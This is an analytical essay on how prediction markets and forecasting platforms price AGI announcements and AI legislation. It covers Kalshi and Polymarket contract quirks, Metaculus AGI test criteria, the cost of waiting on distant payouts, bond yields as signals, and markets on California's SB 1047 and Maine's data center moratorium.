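One account took part in five of these trades, always selling Yes at 13 cents. Another took part in the other six, always selling No at 88 cents, which is equivalent to buying Yes at 12 cents. Their prices never changed, and only the traders on the other side seem to have paid fees, which suggests that both accounts had left standing orders. The market's 12% chance for OpenAI in June therefore came from the offers of two people, or possibly one person with two accounts.

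Those two people may have been well informed, but a standing order stays the same until its owner changes it, whatever the news. The price had also barely moved in half a year. Late in 2025, The Information found that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. Kalshi's price was 15% in early April, and Polymarket's was 12% two months later.

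When the deadline is fixed, a constant price implies a rising monthly chance of an announcement as the deadline approaches. If the chance is the same in each remaining month, a price of 12% with twelve months left implies a monthly chance of 1 − 0.88^(1/12), or about 1.1%. The same price with seven months left implies about 1.8%. Traders may have decided that OpenAI had become two-thirds more likely to make an announcement in any given month, but it is at least as likely that few of them were paying attention.

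Traders' lack of interest is understandable. Someone who bought No at 88 cents in June would earn 12 cents after more than six months if correct, but could lose the full 88 cents over one careless remark. ClearMarket, which grades contract rules for clarity, gave these a C, partly because the trigger leaves so much to discretion.

### A later deadline at a lower price

Kalshi's any-company contract has a different problem, which is easiest to see when its deadlines are set side by side.

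| Announcement by any company | Price on 28 March 2026 | Price on 8 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 April 2028 | 51% | |
| Before 1 July 2028 | 48% | |
| Before 1 January 2029 | 56% | 64% |
| Before 1 January 2030 | 57% | 71% |
| Before 1 January 2031 | 62% | 73% |

As with Kalshi's prices on the release of Claude 5, the first two March prices can't both be right. An announcement made before April 2028 is also made before July, so the price for an announcement before July should be at least as high, but it is three percentage points lower.

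In principle, a trader could profit from this without any opinion about AI. She buys 100 Yes contracts for July at 48 cents and 100 No contracts for April at 49 cents, spending $97 to receive at least $100. If a company announces AGI before April 2028, the July contracts pay $100. If no company does so before July, the April contracts pay $100. If the announcement comes in between, both pay, for a total of $200.

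She also has to pay Kalshi's standard fee, which is 0.07 × 100 × 0.48 × 0.52, or $1.75, on the July contracts and the same amount on the April ones. That brings her total cost to $100.50, so she loses 50 cents unless the announcement falls within one particular three-month window. Even without fees, she would make a riskless $3 on $97 but might wait until July 2028 for it, a return of about 1.4% a year. She could cut the fees by leaving orders for others to take, but if only one filled, she would have an ordinary bet on AGI.

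The opportunity may not have existed at those prices. Suppose buyers were bidding 47 cents for April and sellers were asking 51, while the bid and ask for July were 48 and 52. These quotes are in the right order, with April below July. But if the last person to trade April was a buyer, who paid 51, and the last to trade July was a seller, who received 48, a list of last prices shows April above July. A trader who tried to exploit the difference would pay 52 cents for July Yes and 53 cents for April No, a total of $1.05 for a guaranteed payout of at least $1.

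Old prices can produce the same effect. If the April contract last traded when traders were optimistic and the July contract traded after the mood had changed, a website that lists both is comparing prices from different days. PredictMarketCap's list gives neither the spreads nor the time of each trade, so readers can't tell which cause applies. Neither would be likely in a busy market, because traders would keep both prices up to date and the spreads would be too narrow to explain a three-point error.

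Prices can rise with the deadline and still imply implausible probabilities for individual periods. The March series puts eight points of probability on the second half of 2028, one point on the whole of 2029 and five on 2030. No obvious theory of AI development or corporate publicity explains why an announcement would be so much less likely in 2029 than just before or after. By June the pattern had reversed, with seven points on 2029 and two on 2030. These differences were noise and could not show which year was most likely for an announcement. The general rise between March and June is better evidence than the differences between periods, since all three comparable contracts rose, by between 8 and 14 points.

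Kalshi's contract on OpenAI looked much more orderly on 3 April, with prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices imply a 13% chance (11/85) that OpenAI makes an announcement in 2027 if it has not made one by the start of that year. The equivalent chance for 2028 and 2029 together is 24% (18/74), which is also about 13% a year. Traders may have assumed a steady rate, which is sensible when nobody knows much. If so, the three prices contain little more information than one.

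### What OpenAI gains from the word

A company decides whether to announce AGI partly by considering the consequences for itself. Under OpenAI's former terms with Microsoft, according to the newsletter TechTrenches, its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Press reports cited by the newsletter say that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

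On 27 April 2026 the two companies changed the deal. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress.

Before the change, OpenAI could have saved money at Microsoft's expense by establishing that it had AGI. An executive's casual remark could have become evidence in a dispute between the companies, so OpenAI had good reason to keep its staff from making one. Since April, a formal declaration no longer relieves OpenAI of the payments, and a casual remark carries much less risk. This would make a formal announcement less likely and casual claims more likely, which is roughly what happened at the Astra briefing. Brockman himself mentioned that the trigger no longer existed when the reporter asked about a declaration. Still, it is easy to fit an explanation to events afterwards, and TechTrenches presents the dates only as a sequence, without claiming that they show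 a motive.

OpenAI still has other incentives that affect how it talks about AGI. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and argues that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it that way. The company had also confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a share listing. A company in that position wants to sound impressive, but its lawyers will probably want to keep flat factual claims about AGI out of anything investors might rely on. Adding "for me personally" lets a claim about AGI sound impressive while presenting it as an opinion.

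The effect on a forecast can be written down. The chance of an announcement is

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI).

Suppose two traders are betting on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a deadline. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by then. She expects the company to announce it 84% of the time if it does, and to make a false or premature claim 4% of the time if it doesn't. Her price is 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 12%. The second puts the chance of AGI at 60%, but expects OpenAI to announce it only 18% of the time, with a 3% chance of a premature claim if it doesn't have AGI. His price is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.03, also 12%. They have no reason to trade with each other, even though he thinks AGI is six times as likely as she does.

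A change in the price is just as hard to interpret. The Microsoft amendment changed OpenAI's reasons for announcing AGI but not any of its models. Kalshi's price for 2026 was 15% a few weeks before the amendment, and Polymarket's was 12% a few weeks after. The amendment could explain the difference, but so equally could the two markets' different rules or the habits of two account holders.

A stricter contract, which paid only if OpenAI published a written statement on its website that a named model is AGI, would have made the Brockman question easy. But it would still pay if the statement were false, and it wouldn't pay if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it. Readers who want to learn about the technology need evidence of what the model can do, and none of the three contracts requires a test score. OpenAI's GDPval test, which measures performance on economically valuable tasks from 44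 occupations, comes fairly close to the charter's definition. According to TechTrenches, OpenAI left GDPval out of both the Astra announcement and the system card, its technical safety report on the model. The newsletter concedes that even a high score wouldn't prove AGI, since the tasks are far smaller than whole jobs.

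## The date of AGI and the cost of a distant payout

Metaculus, a forecasting platform without trading, has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first general one will. Both questions define AGI by a list of tests instead of an announcement, and some of those tests are now outdated. In late October 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one.

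### Four tests for a weakly general AI

The easier question began under a grander title, as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its original text requires one system to pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could complete easily:

- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
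- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense settles the matter.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
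- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report on its progress in the game. A developer can settle the question with a demonstration, or with a confident and credible statement that an existing system can do all of this. If people disagree, the question's author, listed as Anthony, and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote.

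Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports his list, which credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question, however, requires a single model to pass every test. A current model could probably match all three results, but it would still have to meet the question's conditions for each test.

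The Loebner Prize no longer exists. The society that ran it, AISB, lists the 2019 event as the latest in its *Loebner Prize Archives* (2019). The silver medal was for a program that could fool half the judges in a typed conversation (International Herald Tribune, 2001), and no program ever won it. The words "of the type" allow a similar test to count, but somebody has to decide what winning the silver medal would have required. Metaculus' administrators have read the clause as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. On that reading, a chatbot that fools members of the public for a few minutes hasn't passed. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argued that this was the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one.

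The SAT clause is hard to settle because it limits the training data. A system that solves olympiad problems can do school mathematics, but a model trained on much of the web has very likely seen more than ten SAT papers, and the leading developers don't publish their training data. Read strictly, the clause would require a company to train a model without the SAT papers, which no company has a commercial reason to do. The Winograd test is the easiest to settle, since the rules allow any comparable set of sentences on which people score at least 90%.

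The Atari game's limit of 100 hours is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested a new exploration program against an established one, Go-Explore, which reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of its runs, at a median of 42 million frames. If those are screen frames, that is about 194 hours of play, nearly twice the limit. Go-Explore also can't answer SAT questions. Completing the level doesn't prove much, because a player needs to visit only 15 of the 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). A general model that had read a walkthrough might do far better than a specialist program, and the rules limit SAT papers but don't mention walkthroughs.

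A question with a list of tests like this can't resolve Yes until every test has been passed. If each test had an independent 80% chance of a clear pass by the end of 2027, the chance of passing all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader bet on No because of the Atari game and the single-system clause. Another refused to bet because "industry experts", whom he considered biased, would decide the outcome. Metaculus' own question was still open ten months after the Manifold market's deadline.

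### A model car and two hours of questions

The harder question drops the Atari game and adds a robot. A copy from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* again requires a single system with four abilities:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans.
- It can control suitable robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
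- It averages at least 90% on a set of questions from many academic and professional fields, compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

The last two are ordinary benchmarks, and companies were already reporting scores above 90% on the Hendrycks questions by late 2024. The Turing test and the car each need only one good demonstration, but somebody has to stage a two-hour contest and a robot assembly and then show that the same system did both. Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The rules accept an equivalent kit, so the question can still be resolved if the Ferrari goes out of production. Longterm Wiki also summarises an earlier analysis that found AI systems closest to passing the language tests and behind on robotics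 and coding. Coding has improved a great deal since, so robotics is now the part likely to cause the delay.

An apparent inconsistency in the forecasts supports this. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general system. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because different people answered the two questions and medians don't add exactly. But the order makes sense if many forecasters think an AI could outthink every human before it can build a model car.

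Some people think the bar is too low even with the robot. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the system that settles the question not deserving to be called AGI. That figure comes from seven traders and 77 units of play money, in a market that stays open until 3000.

### Dates that move

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) have dates as answers instead of a yes or no. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the crowd's probability.

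| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| About spring 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

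Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by 16 months, although AI was advancing quickly. The passage of time alone could explain the whole slip, even if forecasters became no more pessimistic. In August 2025 they put 25% on a date before 9 January 2026. Once that date had passed without a result, the remaining 75% had to be rescaled to 100%, so the new median fell where the old forecast had reached 25 + 75/2, or 62.5%. The old forecast reached 50% in April 2027 and 75% in June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, it reached 62.5% around late 2028, close to the July 2026 median of August 2028.

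The move in the opposite direction that autumn does look like a change of mind. In about three months, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the date for general AI nearly two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in that period, but two snapshots can't show what caused the change. Such jumps have happened before. The Decoder once reported that the median for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, and January 2026 passed without the forecast coming true.

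The October forecast also puts a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this may come from people who haven't updated their answers. But the rules also allow past dates, because the official date is the day somebody first described the winning system in public, even if the judges recognise it later. A forecaster who believes an existing model qualifies should therefore enter a date in the past.

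Manifold's estimate has been steadier, with *Will we get AGI before 2028?* at 15% in both December 2025 and May 2026. The question describes AGI loosely, as an ability to understand, learn and apply intelligence "much like a human being", and requires a public announcement. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, and general AI somewhat less than 25%.

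Manifold also has a version of the harder Metaculus question with identical criteria. In April 2026 it showed 2036, about three years later than Metaculus did that spring. But Manifold displays the average year, while Metaculus displays the median. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2030, a 25% chance in 2035 and a 25% chance in 2060, the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, but the average is about 2039. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, so the average is usually later than the median even when two groups hold the same beliefs.

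### How much is definition

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, gives the panel's definition of AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the last prediction for the coming year in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. That prediction is simply "AGI 2027", and the report provides no definition by which to grade it. By the report's own count, two of its previous ten predictions were fully right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

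The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute's median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. An unconditional median, comparable to Metaculus's, would fall after 2050, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047.

The dates from September 2027 to 2050 span more than two decades, and differences in definition clearly account for part of that. On Metaculus, where many of the same people probably forecast both questions, the date for the harder list of tests was about five years later than the date for the easier one in August 2025, and three years later in October 2026. But the middle half of the October forecast for general AI alone covers eight and a half years, so disagreement and doubt about one set of tests spread the dates more than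 switching to the other set did.

Definitions matter more in surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that in one survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to use, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question without changing what it defines can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. They conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates.

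IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* also describes a dispute over which people the machine has to match. Metaculus requires the 75th percentile of school pupils on one test, while the institute's panel requires the top tenth of professionals in almost everything. These two standards would probably produce different dates.

### Money that waits five years

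A forecaster on Metaculus can predict AGI in 2050 without staking money, but a trader who wants to bet on that date has to put up money now and wait. Kalshi's longest AGI contract in 2026, on whether any company would announce AGI before 2031, already required a wait of more than four years.

Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 in five years if AGI has arrived, a No contract pays $1 if it hasn't, and everybody knows the chance of arrival is 60%. Money invested elsewhere earns 5% a year, so a dollar in five years is worth $1/1.05⁵, or 78.4 cents, today. Traders will therefore pay at most 0.6 × 78.4, or 47 cents, for a Yes contract and 0.4 × 78.4, or 31 cents, for a No contract.

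If Yes costs less than 47 cents, buyers push its price up. If it costs more than 69 cents, No costs less than 31, and buyers of No push the Yes price down. Between 47 and 69 cents, neither Yes nor No offers a better return than the investment elsewhere, so a wrong price can persist.

If D is today's value of a dollar paid at the deadline and q is the true chance of the event, the Yes price can sit anywhere from Dq to 1 − D(1 − q). The width of that range is 1 − D, regardless of q. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the range is about 5 cents wide for a one-year contract, 22 cents for five years and 39 cents for ten. For a contract on AGI by the end of 2050, if the panel's 40% is the true chance, any price from 12 to 81 cents could persist without traders correcting it.

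The effect is largest for unlikely events. If the true chance is 5% and the deadline is four years away, a No contract is worth only 78 cents today, so the Yes price can stay as high as 22 cents. A 20% price on a distant and implausible event may therefore reflect the wait for the payout more than the chance of the event.

The range is a little narrower for many AGI contracts because they pay Yes buyers as soon as AGI is announced, while No buyers must wait for the deadline. If Yes would pay after two and a half years on average, a Yes contract in the 60% example is worth 53 cents, and the range becomes 53 to 69 cents, with a midpoint slightly above the true chance. Traders can also sell early, as Foster McCoy did with his Gemini contracts, but they profit quickly only if someone else corrects the price first.

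Interest from the venue helps much more. Say that a trader pays p for a contract and the venue pays 4% a year on that money, whichever side wins. She breaks even when

p × 1.05⁵ = q + p × (1.04⁵ − 1).

That gives p = q/1.06, or 57 cents for Yes and 38 for No. The price can now stay wrong only between 57 and 62 cents, a range of less than 6 points instead of 22. If the venue paid the full 5%, this range would disappear.

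In 2024, Kalshi began paying interest on both cash and open positions, at a variable rate that started at about 4%. Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward in 2025, but only for positions in selected long-running contracts. The wait should therefore distort an AGI price less on Kalshi than on a Polymarket contract without the reward, provided that Kalshi's rate keeps up with what traders can earn elsewhere. Interest can't fix thin trading, though, and small traders may not bother to collect a few cents, however long the wait.

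### What a dollar is worth after AGI

The calculation so far leaves out how AGI might change the usefulness of a dollar. An extra dollar would matter less if AGI made everybody rich, and a winning contract would be worthless if AGI killed everybody. The exchange might also fail, or a government might change the rules, before the contract pays out.

Let v be the value of a dollar in the world with AGI compared with a dollar in the world without it. A Yes buyer gains 1 − p in the first world and loses p in the second. Leaving the wait aside, she breaks even when

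q × v × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p, so p = qv / (qv + 1 − q).

If every trader believes AGI has a 60% chance of arriving and that a dollar will be worth half as much if it does, the market settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. Buyers of No break even at the same price, so there is no range this time.

The value of v may not be below one. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI might value the winnings more after AGI. An investor might too, if he thinks a millionth of the world's wealth will buy a millionth of an enormous output. If a dollar were worth twice as much after AGI, the same 60% belief would support a price of 75%. To infer from a price of 43% how likely traders think AGI is, an outsider therefore has to guess what they think money will be worth, and traders may disagree about both.

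The two distortions also combine. With a five-year wait, no interest and a dollar worth half as much after AGI, a Yes contract is worth 0.784 × 43, or 34 cents, and a No contract is worth 0.784 × 57, or 45 cents. The Yes price can then sit anywhere from 34 to 55 cents, a range that excludes the true chance of 60%. If somebody pushed the price up to 60 cents, traders who knew that 60% was the true chance would make money by selling.

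### Ways around the wait

One proposal is to replace the long contract with a chain of one-year contracts. Each pays the price of the next one, except the last, which pays according to whether AGI has arrived. Traders then don't have to lock up money for more than a year.

However, each link in the chain can be priced accurately only if the next one is. Suppose the price is 40 cents and an informed trader is sure that the chance is 60%. She buys, and a year later the contract pays the price of the next link. With interest at 5% a year, that price has to be 42 cents for her to break even. If the price rises by five points a year as other traders come round to her view, she earns 12.5% and has good reason to trade. If it stays at 40 cents, she earns less than she would from a savings account, even though she is right, and her only remedy is to keep buying each new link until the last. An ordinary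 contract that she can sell after a year leaves her in much the same position. The chain adds a guaranteed exit without a spread, which is useful but doesn't give other traders the knowledge they lack.

Loans address the problem more directly. Manifold has at times lent users back part of their stakes in long-running bets. If a venue lends back 80% of the stake without interest, the range in the 60% example shrinks to 57 to 62 cents, about the same as with 4% interest. A play-money platform can create the money it lends, but with real money somebody must fund the loan and collect repayment from traders who lose. A loan at the market rate of 5% would not narrow the range, because the trader would pay as much in interest as she could earn on the money she got back.

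Traders could also stake shares in an index fund instead of dollars, so that the stake grows while they wait. That would remove most of the cost of waiting, but it would complicate v, since share prices, and therefore the winners' payout, would probably change a great deal if AGI arrived.

Forecasters on Metaculus don't stake money, which removes most of the cost of waiting but also much of the reward. The two AGI questions there close on 1 January 2200 and 24 December 2199, and a forecaster who leaves an outdated answer on one of them for a year loses little that she would notice. The distortion from v can still occur. Suppose a forecaster wants the best expected Brier score but cares half as much about her score in a world with AGI as in one without it. If she thinks the probability of AGI is 60%, her best answer is 43%, the same as in the market.

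In an extreme case, Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and 168 forecasters put the chance at 1%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% has nothing to gain from saying so, because nobody would be left to award the points if humans went extinct. Many of the 168 may sincerely believe 1%, but their forecasts look the same as those of people who answer low because they can only earn points if humans survive.

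In *Save 2050*, a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest scoring distant claims before anyone knows the answer. A platform could check shorter-term indicators, score forecasts in stages against the current consensus, or use peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers relate to those of others. They advise labelling all such scores as provisional. That seems right, because someone who is correct decades early will look wrong by most of these measures until others come to agree. For AGI, shorter-term indicators look the most promising. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores resolve quickly, and someone who keeps getting them right deserves some trust on the longer question, but not much, since skill over one year may not carry over to twenty.

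### What bond yields might show

Investors already trade on the distant future in a market far larger than any for event contracts. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, three economists, argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that bond yields can serve as a forecast of advanced AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way they save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates, the rates after inflation. A common formula for this is

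r = ρ + x + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, no extinction risk, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 10%, or the yearly risk of extinction to 8%, the rate would be 11%.

Forecasting from interest rates has two advantages over an AGI contract. First, nobody has to define AGI or decide whether it has arrived, because only growth and survival matter. Second, rates rise whether people expect rapid growth or extinction. A person who expects extinction gains nothing from a Yes contract that pays out afterwards, but she can borrow at today's rates and spend the money now.

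The signal from bond yields may be faint, however. In October 2026, 35 Metaculus forecasters expected world output to grow by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for five years, then has a 30% chance of growing by 7.4% a year for the next five and otherwise continues at 2%. With the same values of ρ and γ, and no extinction risk, the real yield on a ten-year bond would be about 3.8%, against 3.0% with no chance of AGI. If AGI raised growth to 20% a year, the yield would be 4.9%. So even if bond investors took AGI very seriously, yields might rise by less than a percentage point if they expected only 7.4% growth from it.

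Many other things move real yields by that much, including government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks' bond purchases. Building data centres can also raise yields, because companies borrow heavily to pay for it, and those companies may expect good profits without expecting AGI. The problem with v also applies to yields in another form. If AGI makes people richer, they will need a bond's fixed payment less, so the AGI scenario affects the bond's price less than its probability would suggest.

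The argument also depends on bondholders sharing in the growth. If the gains went to a small group of owners, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would lower interest rates. Greater uncertainty can have the same effect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish partly answer these objections with data from many countries, in which higher growth expectations went together with higher long-term real rates. Those data come from ordinary changes in growth, so the relationship may not hold in an economy without precedent.

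It is also hard to profit from being right. An investor who thinks yields are too low can bet that they will rise, but she profits only when others come to agree with her or when the growth arrives. Until then she pays to hold the position, much like the trader in the chain of short contracts. Pension funds and insurers, which hold many long bonds to match what they owe customers, may have little interest in correcting the price.

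In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had led investors to expect rapid growth or extinction sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average, yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the economists' model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth, became less worried about extreme outcomes, or both.

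The result is evidence against the idea that bond traders were steadily coming to expect AGI in those years, though weaker evidence than it first appears. Yields respond to how a release compares with what investors expected, so an impressive model can lower them if investors had hoped for more. Other economic news in the same weeks can also move yields. The sample of releases is small and ends before the models of 2025 and 2026, which changed forecasters' views far more.

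## AI laws and government rules

Traders can check whether a law has passed much more easily than whether AGI has arrived, because official records give the date of each legislative vote and of the governor's or president's signature or veto. They can also base their forecasts on how often earlier bills became law. US state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 of them (about 12%) became law, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A bill's chances are much higher once it passes the legislature. Forecasters who discussed California's best-known AI bill in 2024 assumed that the state's governor usually vetoes 15% of the bills sent to him.

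### SB 1047 and the governor of California

That bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety rules on companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Bustamante gives its history in a legal summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. On 15 August, after advice from industry, Wiener removed plans for a new regulator and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to act.

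Based on the usual veto rate of 15%, SB 1047 had an 85% chance of becoming law, but traders were much less confident that it would. In the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, some participants defended the 15% figure, while others pointed to opposition from Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and to Newsom's hopes of becoming president. On 20 September, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed a 77% chance that he would veto the bill, 17% that he would sign it and 6% that he would let the deadline pass. He vetoed it nine days later.

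Raising the probability of a veto from 15% to 50% takes evidence that is 5.7 times as likely if a veto is coming as if it isn't. Raising it from 15% to 77% takes evidence 19 times as likely. One politician's opposition and a guess about the governor's ambitions hardly seem strong enough for that, but Newsom had also given traders better evidence on 17 September, when he said at a technology conference that he worried about the bill's chilling effect on AI development.

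Polymarket and Metaculus would have resolved their questions on SB 1047 differently if Newsom had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. In California, a bill becomes law without the governor's signature if he doesn't act by the deadline. According to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?*, Polymarket's contract, which had $554,000 in volume from 519 traders, depended only on whether the bill became law. Metaculus required Newsom to sign it, according to the criteria in Manifold's copy of the question. Manifold traders gave a 6% chance that the bill would become law without his signature.

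They don't seem to have applied this to their other bets. If the chance of a signature was 17%, the copy of the Metaculus question should also have stood at 17%, but it stood at 23%. Manifold's main question, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, should have stood at 23%, the sum of 17% and 6%, but it stood at 26%. Under that question's rules, a bill so weakened that it did essentially nothing would not have counted.

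In Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047, the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier* (2024), the final forecast from 118 forecasters was a 1% chance that the bill would become law. This is little evidence of their foresight, because the question stayed open until the day after the veto.

A year later Newsom signed a different AI safety law, SB 53, and Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* resolved Yes. Traders who bet against SB 1047 had been right about that bill, but its market price was not a reliable guide to whether California would regulate AI developers.

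### A pause on data centers in Maine

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would bar state agencies and towns from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The House vote was 79 to 62, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). A Kalshi contract on whether the bill, or an equivalent one, would become law before 1 May stood at 15% on 13 April, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will LD 307 (or equivalent legislation imposing a moratorium on large data* (2026).

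Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her veto letter, Mills (2026) wrote that she would have signed it if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay. An override required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the bill had won only 56% of the House vote. The price of 15% was therefore a good forecast, although including the exemption would probably have reversed the outcome.

Forecasts of federal legislation in 2025 were easier to get right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* asked a crowd of forecasters, who don't trade, whether Congress would regulate AI systems or their development before 2026. The final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. Polymarket's contract on a US AI safety bill that year also resolved No, on $128,900 of volume, according to Orrery's *enacts AI safety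 bill in 2025?*

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | SB 1047 becomes law (Manifold) | 26% | No | 0.068 |
| 20 September 2024 | Newsom signs SB 1047 (Manifold) | 17% | No | 0.029 |
| 13 April 2026 | Maine's pause becomes law before May (Kalshi) | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| End of 2025 | Congress regulates AI before 2026 (RAND) | 1% | No | 0.000 |

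All four errors are small, but a constant forecast of 12%, the share of state AI bills that became law, would have had an error of 0.014 on each event, lower than every forecast here except the last. Because none of these events happened, they can't show whether traders would have recognised a bill that was going to succeed.

### A moratorium "anywhere in the United States"

Polymarket has a broader contract on data centers, which runs until 31 December 2026. According to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, it pays Yes if "a bill" that stops approvals for new AI data centers or major expansions "anywhere in the United States" becomes law by then. The bill must either describe the facilities as AI data centers or something similar, or apply to all data centers. A signature is enough, even if the moratorium starts later or a court blocks it.

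PolyPulse's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* shows the price of Yes at 25.5% in mid-March. The price had risen to about 48% by 17 April. Orrery's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* shows it at 81% on the evening of 24 April, the day of the Maine veto, down only 1.5 points in 24 hours. In May, Yes traded at 91 to 95 cents.

If traders had been relying on Maine, the price should have fallen sharply after the veto. They may have expected another state to act. Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, and if each had an independent 10% chance of passing one, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%. Traders may also have decided that local laws count. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports that some towns and counties, including some in Maine, already had moratoria when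 Mills vetoed the bill.

The rules are unclear on whether a local law is enough. "Anywhere in the United States" seems to include a county, and S&P Global reports that Montgomery County's council adopted an 18-month pause for projects without building permits. But councils often act by ordinance or resolution instead of a bill, and the main resolution source is "official information from the US Government", an unlikely source for county zoning rules. Oakland's council approved a 45-day pause in October, and San Francisco approved a similar one, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. The contract sets no minimum length, so a 45-day pause in one city could in principle pay as much as a permanent national ban.

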